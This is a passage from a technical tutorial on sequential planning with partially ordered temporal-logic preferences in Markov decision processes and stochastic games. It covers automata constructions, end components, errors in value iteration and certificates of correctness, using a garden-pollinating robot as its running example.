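*Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives*, by Kulkarni, Fu and Topcu, considers several goals at once by sorting outcomes into layers. An outcome has rank 0 if no other outcome is better. Among the remaining outcomes, those with none better have rank 1, and so on. An outcome's rank is therefore the length of the longest chain of successively better outcomes above it. For Bob, p1 has rank 0, p2 and p3 have rank 1, and p4 has rank 2.

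A better outcome always has a smaller rank, but the converse can fail when outcomes are not comparable. If Bob added "photograph the garden" without comparing it with anything, it would have rank 0, like p1. A robot that only photographed the garden would then achieve the best possible rank.

Without an opponent, the search for a policy tests, for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, whether the robot can almost surely reach Y_k, the set of states with rank k or less. The first k that passes is the smallest rank the robot can guarantee. In the toy example, F2 and F3 both have rank 0, so the search finds action b on the first test.

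Kulkarni, Fu and Topcu give a running-time bound that is quadratic in the size of the model and linear in the largest rank. The bound also covers games with an opponent. For an MDP, the near-linear algorithm makes each test faster. Since the sets Y_k grow with k, a binary search would also reduce the number of tests. With 100 ranks, it would take about 7 tests instead of up to 100.

### Why the robot must be able to stop

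The search assumes that a robot can end its run when it reaches a good enough state, so it can always secure the rank of its starting state by stopping immediately. If the robot cannot stop freely, passing through a good state does not guarantee a good outcome, because a robot that has secured p3 may have to fly on to the daisies. The target should then contain only end states, as in the garden.

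Kulkarni, Fu and Topcu require a policy to stop on every infinite path, including those with probability zero. This rules out repeating the slow move until it works, because the move could in principle fail forever. Any policy that meets the requirement has a fixed limit on the length of its runs. With a limit of k attempts, the robot misses the tulips with probability 0.2ᵏ, so it no longer reaches them with probability one. Rahmani and colleagues avoid this conflict by requiring only that runs end with probability one.

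### Is the result undominated?

The paper calls its solution "non-dominated almost-sure winning". Dominance compares only the policies' worst outcomes, which are the possible outcomes of a policy for which no other possible outcome is worse. One policy dominates another if some worst outcome of the first is better than some worst outcome of the second, and no worst outcome of the second is better than any worst outcome of the first. The theorem states that no policy dominates one that secures the smallest rank.

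That is true without an opponent if the ranking is complete, but it can fail if the ranking is incomplete. Suppose w is better than x and y is better than z. Stopping at the start is worse than all four, and no other pairs are comparable. The only available policies are P, which ends in x or z, and Q, which ends in x or y. Both can end in x, which has rank 1, so the search may return either. But Q dominates P, because y is better than z.

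Every policy may even be dominated by another. Suppose a1 is better than b1, b2 is better than c1, and c2 is better than a2, again with no other comparisons. Then a policy that ends in a1 or a2 dominates one that ends in b1 or b2. That second policy dominates one that ends in c1 or c2, which in turn dominates the first.

A weaker guarantee still holds. Suppose the chosen policy's worst rank is k, and let v be one of its outcomes with that rank. No other policy can have only outcomes strictly better than v, because its worst rank would then be smaller than k.

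Testing more sets gives a stronger guarantee. The procedure starts with the set of all outcomes and tries removing one that has nothing below it in the set. If the robot can still end in the remaining set almost surely, that outcome stays out; otherwise it is kept for good. This repeats until no more outcomes can be removed, which takes at most one test per outcome. No policy can be certain of ending in a smaller increasing set within the one that remains. In the example with P and Q, z is removed, which rules out P. The order of removal may affect the result, so the user should choose which outcomes to try removing first.

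### Adding an opponent

In the full model of Kulkarni, Fu and Topcu, two players with exactly opposite preferences move at the same time. The search is the same, except that player 1 must reach Y_k almost surely whatever the opponent does. It finds the smallest rank that player 1 can guarantee. Only player 1 may end the run, since the opponent could otherwise end it before player 1 had achieved anything.

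Beyond this guarantee, the formal definition requires that, against every opponent strategy, no alternative strategy dominates player 1's. Suppose player 1 can either take b or let the opponent choose between a and c, where a is better than b and b is better than c. Taking b gives the best guarantee, but letting the opponent choose is better if the opponent picks a, so no strategy is best against both choices. In their 2024 paper on games without chance, Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that the strategy with the best guarantee may be dominated in this sense.

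The 2025 paper's experiment uses the drone-delivery example on a 5-by-5 grid with a limit of 10 rounds. Drone B tries to stop drone A from delivering its three packages. Each move reaches the intended cell with probability 0.8 and otherwise ends in an adjacent cell. If the drones meet, either can attack the other. Drone B starts at cell (3, 0), and the question is where A should start.

From some cells, A can secure rank 0, so these are the best places to start. From others, such as (0, 1), (0, 3) and (1, 2), it can secure only rank 3, which means no deliveries. If A starts at (0, 1), B can reach every pick-up point first. A designer could use such a map to choose a depot, but rank 0 includes both "package 1" and "packages 2 and 3", so the guarantee does not determine which A delivers.

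### A lemma that fails

To connect the two players' guarantees, the paper uses a lemma that the two players' ranks for any outcome always add up to the same number, the largest rank. Kulkarni and colleagues make the same claim for games without chance. It fails for the chain a, b, c with an unrelated outcome d:

| Outcome | Player 1's rank | Opponent's rank | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 2 | 2 |
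| b | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| c | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The proof assumes that every outcome with nothing below it is in player 1's last layer, but outcome d has nothing below it and is in the first layer. The sum is constant exactly when every outcome lies on a chain of maximum length. This holds for every complete ranking and for Bob's original ranking.

Both papers use the lemma to argue that two strategies with the best guarantees form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can get a better worst outcome by changing only their own strategy. The search does not use the lemma.

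That conclusion can fail as well. Suppose the outcomes are the chain a, b, c and a separate pair in which x is better than y, and stopping early counts as b. Player 1 goes left or right. The opponent then chooses between x and b after left, or between y and b after right. Every strategy of either player has a worst rank of 1, so all of them count as optimal. If player 1 goes right and the opponent plans to choose x after left and y after right, the result is y, but player 1 could get x by going left.

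In games without chance, there are two ways to fix this. One is to accept only rankings for which the sum of the two players' ranks is constant. The other is to define the opponent's rank as the largest rank minus player 1's, but this makes d as bad as a for the opponent, whose preferences don't compare them.

Neither repair is enough when chance is involved. If a coin decides between a and c whatever the players do, each player's worst rank is 2, so the two guarantees add up to 4 instead of 2. The equilibrium can also fail, even with a complete ranking. Suppose a coin toss produces outcome a half the time. Otherwise, player 1 can play safe and get b, or play boldly and let the opponent choose between a and c. Playing safe gives player 1 the better guarantee. The opponent's worst outcome is a in any case, so a plan to choose a counts as optimal. Against that plan, player 1 would do better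 by playing boldly.

*An Automata-Based Approach to Games with ω-Automatic Preferences* (Bruyère, Filiot and Grandmont, 2026) defines a player's value in games without chance as the set of plays that the player can guarantee to improve upon. This avoids reducing an incomplete preference to one number.

### The price of certainty

Suppose one policy achieves p1 with probability 0.999 and p4 with probability 0.001, while another always achieves p3. The search picks the second policy because its worst rank is 1, while the first policy's is 2. The second policy has higher expected utility only if the gain in utility from p4 to p3 is more than 999 times the gain from p3 to p1.

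If no policy can rule out p4, as in the miniature garden, the search accepts every policy, even one that never leaves the ground.

The drone experiment may have a similar problem. If a slip can lead to any adjacent cell, ten slips in a row could keep drone A moving back and forth between two cells until time ran out. Ten slips in a row have a probability of only about one in ten million, but because this is above zero, A could not guarantee a delivery that takes it beyond those cells. The reported rank of 0 therefore suggests that the model restricts slips in some way, or handles them less strictly than the definition requires.

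A more practical approach is to use the guarantee as a constraint. Once the search has found the smallest rank the robot can secure, the planner removes every action that could lose this guarantee and uses the remaining actions to maximise a weighted sum of probabilities. If the battery limits every run, all policies that use only these actions keep the guarantee. In the miniature garden, the planner removes no actions, and the weights decide between B and C. If the robot could secure p3, the planner would rule out p4 and then look for the best chances of p1 and p2.

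## Goals about runs that never end

Suppose Bob installs a charging station, so that the robot can fly for as long as he likes. He now wants it to keep returning to the tulips, or else to go back to its shed and stay there. Such goals concern traces that never end, so they need LTL instead of LTLf. Tumova and colleagues describe two patterns that cover many of these tasks:

- Infinitely often, □◇φ: at every instant, φ holds then or later. This suits patrols.
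- Eventually always, ◇□φ: from some instant on, φ holds forever. This suits systems that should settle down.

The two patterns are equivalent on finite traces but differ on infinite ones. A robot that alternates between tulips and daisies satisfies □◇t but not ◇□t. Neither pattern limits the waiting time, so a robot that visits the tulips at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on also satisfies □◇t.

The preference automaton ranks a finished run by the state in which it ends. A patrol never ends, so its ranking depends on which automaton states it visits infinitely often. The state at any given step does not determine which goals the patrol meets. A robot that is over the tulips at step 1,000 may never return, and one that has not visited them by then may later start visiting them regularly.

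### Automata that have to guess

A Büchi automaton accepts an infinite trace if it visits accepting states infinitely often while reading the trace. Two states are enough for □◇t. The automaton is in the accepting state when the latest label includes t and in the other state otherwise.

No deterministic Büchi automaton recognises ◇□t. Suppose one did. If it reads only labels with t, it must eventually enter an accepting state. We can then give it one label without t, followed by labels with t until it enters an accepting state again, and repeat this forever. The resulting trace has infinitely many labels without t, so it violates the goal, but the automaton accepts it.

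A nondeterministic automaton may have several possible next states for the same label, and it accepts a trace if at least one of its runs on that trace is accepting. For ◇□t, a run can stay in the initial state for any number of steps before moving to an accepting state. The run is accepting if t holds from then on, and it gets stuck if it reads a label without t.

In the product with an MDP, the policy makes these guesses by picking one of the automaton's possible next states along with each action, based only on the past. This can give a wrong answer. Suppose a fair coin is tossed at every step, and the goal is that each toss comes up heads or tails. One automaton for this goal starts by guessing the next toss. It accepts whatever follows a right guess and gets stuck after a wrong one. It accepts every trace, because one of the two guesses is always right. But the policy has to guess before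 the coin lands, so the product gives a probability of 0.5 for a goal that always holds.

*Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2019) gives a more extreme example, where the automaton has to predict every toss. The chance of n correct predictions in a row is 1/2ⁿ, which tends to 0 as n grows, so the product gives a value of 0. If a wrong guess instead sent the first automaton back to its initial state, the policy could keep guessing until it was right, and the product would give the correct value, 1.

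The probability computed from the product is never too high, because only traces that satisfy the goal have accepting runs. But it can be too low, and a policy that is certain to achieve the best outcome may then look worse to a planner than one that achieves it with probability 0.6. Hahn and colleagues call an automaton good for MDPs if its product with any finite MDP gives the true maximum probability.

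### Safe automata and their sizes

Deterministic automata avoid the problem because the current state and input determine the next state, but they need a more complex acceptance condition. A Rabin automaton has a list of pairs (B, G) of state sets. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits G infinitely often and B only finitely often. A parity automaton has a number on each transition and accepts a run if the largest number that occurs infinitely often is even.

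A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton can make nondeterministic choices only until it first visits an accepting state. The automaton for ◇□t is limit-deterministic, and it works in every finite MDP because the policy can delay the choice until it reaches a part of the MDP where it can keep t true forever. However, limit determinism alone is not enough, because the automaton that predicts a single coin toss also has this property. The usual constructions satisfy further conditions that make the automaton good for MDPs.

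| Automaton | Worst-case size for an LTL formula | Correct in every product? |
|---|---|---|
| Nondeterministic Büchi | exponential | no |
| Limit-deterministic Büchi | doubly exponential | under further conditions |
| Deterministic Rabin or parity | doubly exponential | yes |
| Good for MDPs | doubly exponential in general constructions | yes, by definition |

Esparza, Křetínský and Sickert (2018), in *One Theorem to Rule Them All*, derive nondeterministic, limit-deterministic and Rabin automata from a single theorem and show that their sizes are asymptotically optimal. Esparza, Křetínský and colleagues (2017), in *From LTL and Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata to Deterministic Parity Automata*, convert limit-deterministic automata into parity automata. This conversion can increase the size exponentially, but the whole translation from LTL stays doubly exponential. *New Translations From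 LTL with Past to LDBA and DPA* (2026) obtains the same bound for formulas that can also refer to the past.

An automaton that guesses can need far fewer states than a deterministic one. Weinhuber, De Giacomo and colleagues (2025), in *Good-for-MDP State Reduction for Stochastic LTL Planning*, consider the goal "infinitely often, a holds and b holds exactly n steps later". A deterministic automaton that tracks every occurrence of a has to remember at which of the last n steps a held, which gives 2ⁿ combinations. Their automaton picks one occurrence of a at a time, counts n steps and checks for b. If b is missing, it starts again, so it can still accept the run after a wrong choice. For n = 10 it has 11 states, while two general constructions produce 1,024 and 514 states even after reduction. The method works for any goal of the form □◇φ in which a finite prefix is enough to satisfy φ, and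 its automata are at most exponential in size.

For other formulas, finding the smallest automaton that is good for MDPs is PSPACE-hard. Weinhuber and colleagues therefore use a polynomial-time method that shrinks automata but doesn't always find the smallest. It reduced the automaton for one formula about a message protocol from 261 states to 21.

Preferences add another risk to using these automata. A policy can make wrong guesses that cause the automaton to reject a trace that satisfies the goal. This gains nothing if achieving more goals never lowers the rank. But the rule of Rahmani and colleagues can rank tulips and orchids together below tulips alone, so a policy that achieves both could make the automaton reject the orchid goal and receive too high a rank. Deterministic automata prevent this because each trace has only one run.

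### End components

An end component is a part of the MDP where the agent can stay forever. It consists of a set of states, with at least one permitted action in each, such that no permitted action can lead outside the set and the agent can get from any state in the set to any other using only permitted actions. The states may also have other actions that lead out, but the agent never has to take them.

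End components matter because, with probability 1, every infinite run eventually stays in one. An MDP has finitely many states and actions, so some actions are taken infinitely often. If an action is taken infinitely often, then with probability 1 every state it can lead to is visited infinitely often. The states and actions that recur therefore form an end component.

Conversely, an agent in an end component can visit every state of the component infinitely often with probability one by choosing at random among the permitted actions. It may also manage this without randomness, but then it may need memory. Randour gives the example of an agent that keeps returning to the same junction and must visit two places infinitely often. A deterministic memoryless policy always turns the same way, so it cannot visit both places infinitely often. One bit of memory lets the agent alternate, and a random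 choice at the junction also works with probability one.

To find the maximal end components, which are not part of any larger one, a program repeats three steps until nothing changes:

1. Split the states into strongly connected components.
2. Delete every action that may lead out of its component.
3. Delete every state that has no actions left, and every action that may lead to a deleted state.

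A similar procedure tests whether an agent can satisfy a given set of goals together. Given a Rabin automaton for each goal, the program chooses one pair (B, G) from each automaton. It deletes every product state that belongs to any chosen B and recomputes the maximal end components. If one of them contains a state from every chosen G, an agent in that component can satisfy all the goals with probability one. If not, the program tries another choice of pairs.

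### Two components and three goals

Suppose Bob's property has a walled garden, with beds of tulips and daisies, and a yard, with more daisies and the shed. A one-way gate leads from the garden to the yard. Let h mean that the robot is in the shed. Bob has three goals:

- g1: □◇t, keep visiting tulips;
- g2: □◇d, keep visiting daisies;
- g3: ◇□h, eventually stay in the shed.

He ranks g1 above g2 and g3, does not compare g2 with g3, and ranks "none of these" last. If the robot tries to fly over the wall, it lands in the garden with probability 0.6, and otherwise the wind carries it to the yard. It can also fly round the wall, which always takes it to the yard.

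The garden and the yard are the two maximal end components. The gate does not change this, because the robot can choose not to use it. The automata for these goals only track the latest label, so the tests can run directly on the MDP's states.

| Goals | Garden | Yard |
|---|---|---|
| g1 and g2 | possible: it has both beds | impossible: no tulips |
| g2 alone | possible | possible |
| g3 alone | impossible: no shed | possible: the robot can stay in the shed |
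| g2 and g3 | impossible | impossible: keeping only the shed removes the daisies |

The yard is a single component, but the robot has to choose between two goals there. If it is over the daisies at step 1,000, it can still go on to satisfy g2, g3 or neither.

The planner now adds an end state for each useful combination. In the garden, the new action "settle for g1 and g2" leads to one end state. In the yard, "settle for g2" and "settle for g3" lead to two others. The problem then becomes one of reaching end states, as with finite runs. The table gives the probability that each goal is the best one achieved.

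| Policy | g1 | g2 | g3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the wall; daisies if in the yard | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Over the wall; shed if in the yard | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Round the wall; daisies | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first policy dominates the third because it moves a probability of 0.6 from g2 to the higher-ranked g1. The first two policies are incomparable because they differ only in how they divide a probability of 0.4 between two goals that Bob has not ranked.

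### Several goals with separate probabilities

In *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008) prove that this reduction works for all ω-regular properties, which are those that a Büchi automaton can recognise, including all LTL formulas. Given a threshold r_i for each goal i, their algorithm decides whether a single policy can satisfy every goal i with probability at least r_i, and constructs such a policy if one exists.

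The algorithm forms the product of the MDP with automata for all the goals. For each set R of goals, it finds the states from which some policy satisfies every goal in R with probability one, and adds an action from each of these states to a new end state for R. The probability of goal i becomes the probability of reaching an end state whose set includes i, and linear programming can solve the resulting reachability problem. A policy may now cycle forever without reaching an end state, which could make expected visit counts infinite. Etessami and colleagues therefore remove the states that cannot reach any of the new end states, then show that policies with finite counts are enough.

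The running time is polynomial in the size of the MDP and doubly exponential in the length of the LTL formulas, the same worst case as for a single formula. Graph search replaces linear programming if the question is only whether goals can have probability one or positive probability. Even with two goals, the Pareto front can have too many corners to list. For a fixed list of goals, however, Etessami and colleagues can approximate it to within a factor of 1 + ε in time polynomial in the size of the MDP and 1/ε.

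The policy may need both memory and randomness. In the paper's example, adapted here to the garden, a robot at the tulips can either stay for another round or leave for the daisies through a one-way gate. Bob wants a positive chance that the robot stays at the tulips forever and a positive chance that it ends up at the daisies forever.

- A deterministic policy either leaves at some point or never does, so one of the chances is zero.
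- A memoryless policy that leaves with probability 0.1 in each round will eventually leave, with probability one.
- A policy that tosses a coin once and remembers the result gives each goal a probability of one half.

A memoryless policy is enough in the reduced model because moving to an end state makes the decision permanent, but in the original MDP the robot has to remember that it has decided.

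### Priorities over infinite runs

Lexicographic optimisation also works in the reduced model. If Bob ranks g2 above g3, the resulting policy flies over the wall and chooses daisies in the yard. Deleting suboptimal actions is again not enough, because a robot in the garden could still delay forever and never settle. The linear program avoids this by holding the probability of each higher-ranked goal at its maximum.

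Some problems combine a goal about the whole run with a different kind of objective. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues consider only policies with the highest possible chance of staying safe forever. Among these, they maximise the long-run average reward over the runs that stay safe. An average reward could address the ever longer gaps between visits that □◇t allows. If each visit to the tulips earns one point, the average reward measures how frequent the visits are. The game show from Berthon and colleagues had a condition on every possible run. They allow that condition to be any parity goal, such as a patrol.

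### LTLf+

A newer family of logics builds goals about infinite runs from formulas about finite ones. LTLf+ puts one of four quantifiers over the beginnings of a trace (its non-empty finite prefixes) in front of an LTLf formula φ, and combines the results with "and", "or" and "not". It expresses exactly the same goals as LTL. *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* shows how to turn the DFA for φ into a Büchi automaton for each quantifier.

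| Form | Meaning | Change to the DFA |
|---|---|---|
| ∃φ | some beginning satisfies φ | the automaton never leaves an accepting state |
| ∀φ | every beginning satisfies φ | once it enters a rejecting state, it never leaves |
| ∀∃φ | infinitely many beginnings satisfy φ | none |
| ∃∀φ | all but finitely many beginnings satisfy φ | add a copy that contains only accepting states, and let the policy choose when to move there |

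The resulting automata are all good for MDPs. To combine two of them with "or", the method runs them side by side, so the number of states is the product of their sizes. Combining them with "and" needs twice that many states, because the automaton has to alternate between checking one goal and checking the other. A smaller construction for "or" picks one of the two automata at the start and needs only one state more than the two together. However, this brings back the coin problem. If a coin toss decides whether the robot ends up at the tulips or the daisies, the goal "tulips forever or daisies forever" always holds, but the probability computed from the product of the MDP and the automaton is 0.5.

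PPLTL+ is a similar logic whose finite-trace formulas are evaluated at the latest instant and refer to the past. Their DFAs are at most exponential in size, whereas those for LTLf+ can be doubly exponential. Both logics are harder to use against an opponent, because the automaton can no longer make nondeterministic choices. Hausmann, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Emerson-Lei and Manna-Pnueli Games for LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Synthesis*, built the first solvers for such games. These solvers must handle arbitrary combinations of "infinitely often" and "eventually always" conditions, and with k conditions a winning strategy may need up to k! memory values.

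The prefix ∃∀ also extends Bob's original ranking, which assumed that every run ends, to runs that never end. The robot cannot undo what it has pollinated, so the automaton for p1 to p4 changes state at most twice, and every infinite run eventually stays in one state. Exactly one of ∃∀p1, ∃∀p2, ∃∀p3 and ∃∀p4 therefore holds. For example, a robot that hovers at the start forever now has the outcome p4.

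### Partial orders over infinite runs

Rahmani and colleagues (2024) leave goals about infinite runs to future work. Two extensions from 2025, *Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives* and *Privacy-preserving Nash Equilibrium Synthesis with Partially Ordered Temporal Objectives*, add other players but still build their preference automata from LTLf goals.

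Work on games has considered more general preferences. *Games with ω-Automatic Preference Relations* (2025) uses automata that compare two infinite traces directly. These automata can express any strict partial order on combinations of ω-regular goals, such as a lexicographic order or a count of the goals achieved. This generality can make synthesis hard. In a follow-up paper, Bruyère and colleagues encode a version of Post's correspondence problem, which is often used to prove undecidability, as a synthesis problem for such games.

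For MDPs, nobody seems to have published a complete method for partial orders over infinite runs, but existing theorems nearly provide one. Each stochastic order compares the probabilities of certain sets of outcomes. Whether a run's outcome lies in one of these sets depends only on which of the listed goals the run satisfies, so membership can be expressed by combining those goals with "and", "or" and "not". Since the goals are ω-regular, so is the combination. The algorithm of Etessami and colleagues can take one such property for each set as its objectives. A Pareto optimal policy for these objectives is undominated, for the same reason as with finite runs.

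This argument does not need runs to end, and it works for any rule that ranks runs by the goals they satisfy. The main drawback is the size of the automata, since each property may involve every goal on the list. The strong order also needs a property for every increasing set, and there can be exponentially many such sets.

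## Checking that a computed policy is correct

Even if the model of Bob's garden is accurate, a computed policy can be wrong for him in three ways. The automaton may encode a ranking he does not hold, the policy may not achieve the probabilities the solver reports, or another policy may dominate it. Only Bob can confirm the ranking, but a program can check the other two without relying on the solver that produced the policy.

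### Does the automaton match what the user meant?

The correctness theorem for preference automata does not show whether the formulas themselves are right. A program can still check for signs of a mistake before asking the user anything. For each preference class, it searches for a trace that ends there, first in the automaton alone and then in the product with the MDP. If no trace reaches the class, the class is an artifact of the construction. If some trace reaches it but no run of the MDP does, a formula may be wrong.

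Suppose Bob forgets the "next, eventually" in p1 and writes (¬d ∧ ¬o) U (t ∧ (d ∨ o)). This formula requires the robot to pollinate tulips and another kind at the same instant, but it can only pollinate one kind at a time. A run with tulips and then daisies now satisfies none of the four formulas. If Bob has put a "none of these" goal at the bottom of his ranking, the planner will avoid the runs he likes best, and its output will look normal. The search reveals the mistake because no run reaches the class of p1.

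In the next test, the program describes two runs to Bob in plain words and asks him to compare them. It should show him the automaton's ranking only after he answers, since he may otherwise just agree with it. Rahmani and colleagues work through an example that compares tulips then daisies with orchids then daisies. The first run ends in the class of p1 and the second in the class of p2, so the first is better. The program should also offer "equally good" and "I can't compare them" as separate answers, because the planner treats them differently.

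Bob's automaton has six states, so one trace for each state gives 15 pairs. Twelve of them compare different classes, and the other three test whether the outcomes grouped under p4 are equally good to him. Traces with very different histories can end in the same state, so it is safer to include a trace for every transition. There are 24 transitions if a step can bring tulips, daisies, orchids or nothing. Including them all would expose the mistranslation ◇(t ∧ ○◇(d ∨ o)), because the trace for one of the transitions into the top class would be a run such as daisies, tulips, orchids.

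Random pairs give a rough measure of the errors that remain undetected. If Bob disagreed with the automaton on at least one pair in ten, the chance that he would accept 29 random pairs in a row would be below 5%. The one-in-ten rate is relative to the distribution from which the program draws the pairs. The sample should include runs of policies that the planner rejected, because a policy computed from a wrong ranking may avoid the runs that would reveal the error.

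### Does the policy have the stated probabilities?

Checking starts with the product, because every later number depends on it. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) points out that this step needs no special proof. The solver can provide the product, and a checker can compare each transition with the definition.

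The checker then fixes the policy μ, which leaves a Markov chain, and solves one set of equations for each objective i:

V_i(x) = sum over a of μ(x, a) × (sum over x′ of T(x, a, x′) × V_i(x′)).

At the end states, V_i is 1 if the state counts towards the objective and 0 otherwise. The equations contain no maximum, so an error in the solver's choice of actions cannot carry over into them.

In the full garden, a single pass in order of increasing charge solves these equations, apart from rounding. Subtraction then gives the probability of each outcome, and a negative result would reveal an error. Models with loops are harder, and many solvers use value iteration for them.

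### How value iteration misleads

Suppose strong wind almost always holds the robot at the start. At each step, the robot reaches the tulips with probability 10⁻⁷, its battery fails with probability 10⁻⁷, and otherwise it stays where it is. Success and failure are equally likely, so the true probability of eventually reaching the tulips is 0.5.

Value iteration starts at 0, and its first update gives 10⁻⁷. If the program stops as soon as a value changes by less than 10⁻⁶, it reports 10⁻⁷ when the true value is 0.5. A planner that relied on this number would prefer a route with a 1% chance of success to this one. The threshold limits only the size of the last update, which can be small even when the value is still far from correct, if convergence is slow. Value iteration needs almost 20 million updates to reach 0.49 here.

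A relative threshold, which compares the change with the current value, does better but still not well enough. With a threshold of 10⁻⁶, the program stops after about 900,000 updates and reports 0.083.

By default, the model checkers PRISM and Storm solve MDPs by value iteration in floating-point arithmetic, typically with a convergence threshold of 10⁻⁶. This does not guarantee that the reported probability is close to the true one. Both tools offer interval iteration as an option, and Storm can also calculate with exact fractions.

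### Bounds from both sides

Interval iteration runs value iteration twice. One sequence starts at 0 and rises towards the true value, and the other starts at 1, except in states where the run has failed, and falls towards it. The true value always lies between them, and the program stops when the gap is small enough. In the windy example, the first update gives the bounds 10⁻⁷ and 1 − 10⁻⁷, so the program continues. Closing the gap to 10⁻⁶ takes about 69 million updates. The method is no faster, but it does not stop early with a wrong answer.

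End components, the parts of an MDP where the agent can stay forever, need separate treatment. The robot in the earlier example can hover at the start without using charge, or fly and succeed with probability 0.45. The equation for the start is x = max(x, 0.45), because hovering leads back to the same state. Every number from 0.45 to 1 solves it, so the upper sequence stays at 1. Merging each end component into a single state and keeping only the actions that can leave it fixes this. The equation becomes x = 0.45, and both sequences converge to that value. If a component does not contain the goal and has no way out, its value is 0.

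Other methods also avoid stopping too early. Optimistic value iteration runs only the lower sequence, guesses an upper bound slightly above it, and tests whether the guess is valid. Policy iteration evaluates a policy by solving its equations, improves the policy where it can, and repeats. Its result is exact if it uses fractions instead of floating-point numbers. It solves the windy example at once, since the equation reduces to 2 × 10⁻⁷ × x = 10⁻⁷.

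### Certificates for probabilities

A sound method can still have a faulty implementation. A certificate lets a short independent program check the solver's answer, so the user has to trust less software. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann et al., 2025) presents certificates that can be checked with only one update per state.

To certify an upper bound, the solver supplies a number x(s) for every state. The checker applies one step of value iteration and confirms that no number rises. This is enough because value iteration from 0 starts below x and each update preserves that order, so all later values and their limit stay below x. For the windy start, the correct value of 0.5 passes this check, but a claimed upper bound of 10⁻⁷ fails because one update raises it to almost 2 × 10⁻⁷.

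Checking that no number falls does not prove a lower bound. A false claim that the robot that can hover succeeds with probability 0.9 would pass this check, because hovering leaves the number unchanged. The solver therefore also supplies a distance r(s) for each state with a positive bound. The distance is 0 at the goal, and every other such state needs an action that supports its claimed value and can lead to a state with a smaller distance. The checker rejects the claim of 0.9 because only hovering supports that value, and hovering leads back to the start, where the distance is the same.

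Interval iteration produces valid certificates in exact arithmetic, but small rounding errors often make them invalid. Chatterjee and colleagues found that the standard version produced many invalid certificates. They tested two remedies and got the best results by combining them. One remedy, which Hartmanns proposed in 2022, rounds the lower sequence down and the upper sequence up. The other replaces each update with a weighted average of the old and new values, which makes each sequence move strictly in one direction.

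Chatterjee and colleagues built the method into Storm and wrote a separate checker, which they proved correct in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. Either exact policy iteration or the best interval variant solved and certified 396 of 447 benchmark instances within 15 minutes each. (The two benchmark sets they describe add up to 437.) The measured costs were moderate:

| Task | Cost |
|---|---|
| Certificate from exact policy iteration | usually up to twice the normal time |
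| Certificate from interval iteration | usually 1.5 to 4 times the normal time |
| Generation, up to 100,000 states | usually under a minute |
| Generation, over 10 million states | usually no result in time |
| Verified checker, up to 100,000 states | a few seconds |
| Verified checker, up to a million states | usually under 30 seconds |

The garden's product has 36,649 states, which is well within the easy range. The certificates also helped the developers find bugs in their code. The proof does not cover the programs that build the MDP from its description and read the files, so an error in them would produce a valid certificate for the wrong model.

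In 2023, Schäffeler and Abdulaziz instead verified the algorithms that solve MDPs. A solver verified this way needs no certificate, but it needs a new proof whenever its algorithm changes. A verified checker works with any solver that supplies a certificate, however fast or complicated the solver is.

### Is the policy really undominated?

Correct probabilities do not show that a policy is undominated, because that is a claim about all other policies. A certificate can nevertheless be short. Suppose the policy has values v = (v_1, …, v_N), all the weights w are positive, and every policy has a weighted sum of at most w · v + e. Take any other policy, with values v′, that does at least as well on every objective except possibly i. Then

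w_i × (v′_i − v_i) ≤ w · (v′ − v) ≤ e,

because the other terms of the weighted sum are not negative. Dividing by w_i gives v′_i − v_i ≤ e/w_i. No policy can therefore gain more than e/w_i on objective i without losing on another. If e is 0, the policy is Pareto optimal and hence undominated.

A number x(s) for each product state s gives an upper bound on all policies. At an end state, x(s) is the total weight of the objectives that the state counts towards. At every other state, x(s) must be at least the expected value of x at the next state, for every available action. No policy can then achieve a weighted sum of satisfaction probabilities greater than x at the start state.

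In the miniature garden with policy C's route added, take the weak order and a weight of 1/3 for each objective. The end states for p1, p2, p3 and p4 have the scores 1, 1/3, 1/3 and 0. Let x be 11/15 at the tulips, 0.55 at the start and 0 at the daisies. Each action gives one inequality:

- landing at the tulips: 1/3 ≤ 11/15;
- flying on from the tulips: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1/3 = 11/15;
- landing at the daisies: 0 ≤ 0;
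- setting off for the tulips: 0.6 × 11/15 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.55;
- taking C's route: 0.9 × 1/3 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.3 ≤ 0.55.

Policy B has the values 0.45, 0.45 and 0.75, whose average is also 0.55. So e = 0, which proves that no policy dominates B, even one that randomises or uses memory. If a less precise solver had given 0.5501 for the start, the inequalities would still hold, with e = 0.0001. A policy that dominated B could then gain at most 0.0003 on any one objective.

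Small weights weaken the result. Dividing an error of 10⁻⁶ by a weight of 0.742 leaves a negligible possible gain, but a weight of 10⁻⁶ on {p1} would allow a gain of 1, which excludes no improvement. The calculation also needs a lower bound on the policy's own values, so if these are known only as intervals, the checker should compute e from the lower ends.

The certificates of Chatterjee and colleagues also apply to the weighted problem. If the weights add up to 1, every end state has a score between 0 and 1. One can add a final step from each end state that leads to a single goal with probability equal to the score, and to failure otherwise. The highest probability of reaching the goal then equals the highest weighted sum, so the verified checker can confirm the bound.

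Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz (2024) generalise the method in *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes*. They use Farkas' lemma, which states that when a system of linear inequalities has no solution, some weighted combination of them gives a contradiction. If no policy exceeds every threshold in a given list, there are always weights and numbers x that prove it. Some of the weights may be zero, which is enough to prove that no such policy exists but not to prove Pareto optimality.

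Every Pareto optimal policy has a certificate with positive weights, even if a solver found it with thresholds. For example, weights of 0.625 on {p1, p2} and 0.375 on {p1, p3} certify the randomised policy that the linear program found for the miniature garden. A policy that is undominated only among deterministic ones may have no certificate, because a randomised policy may dominate it.

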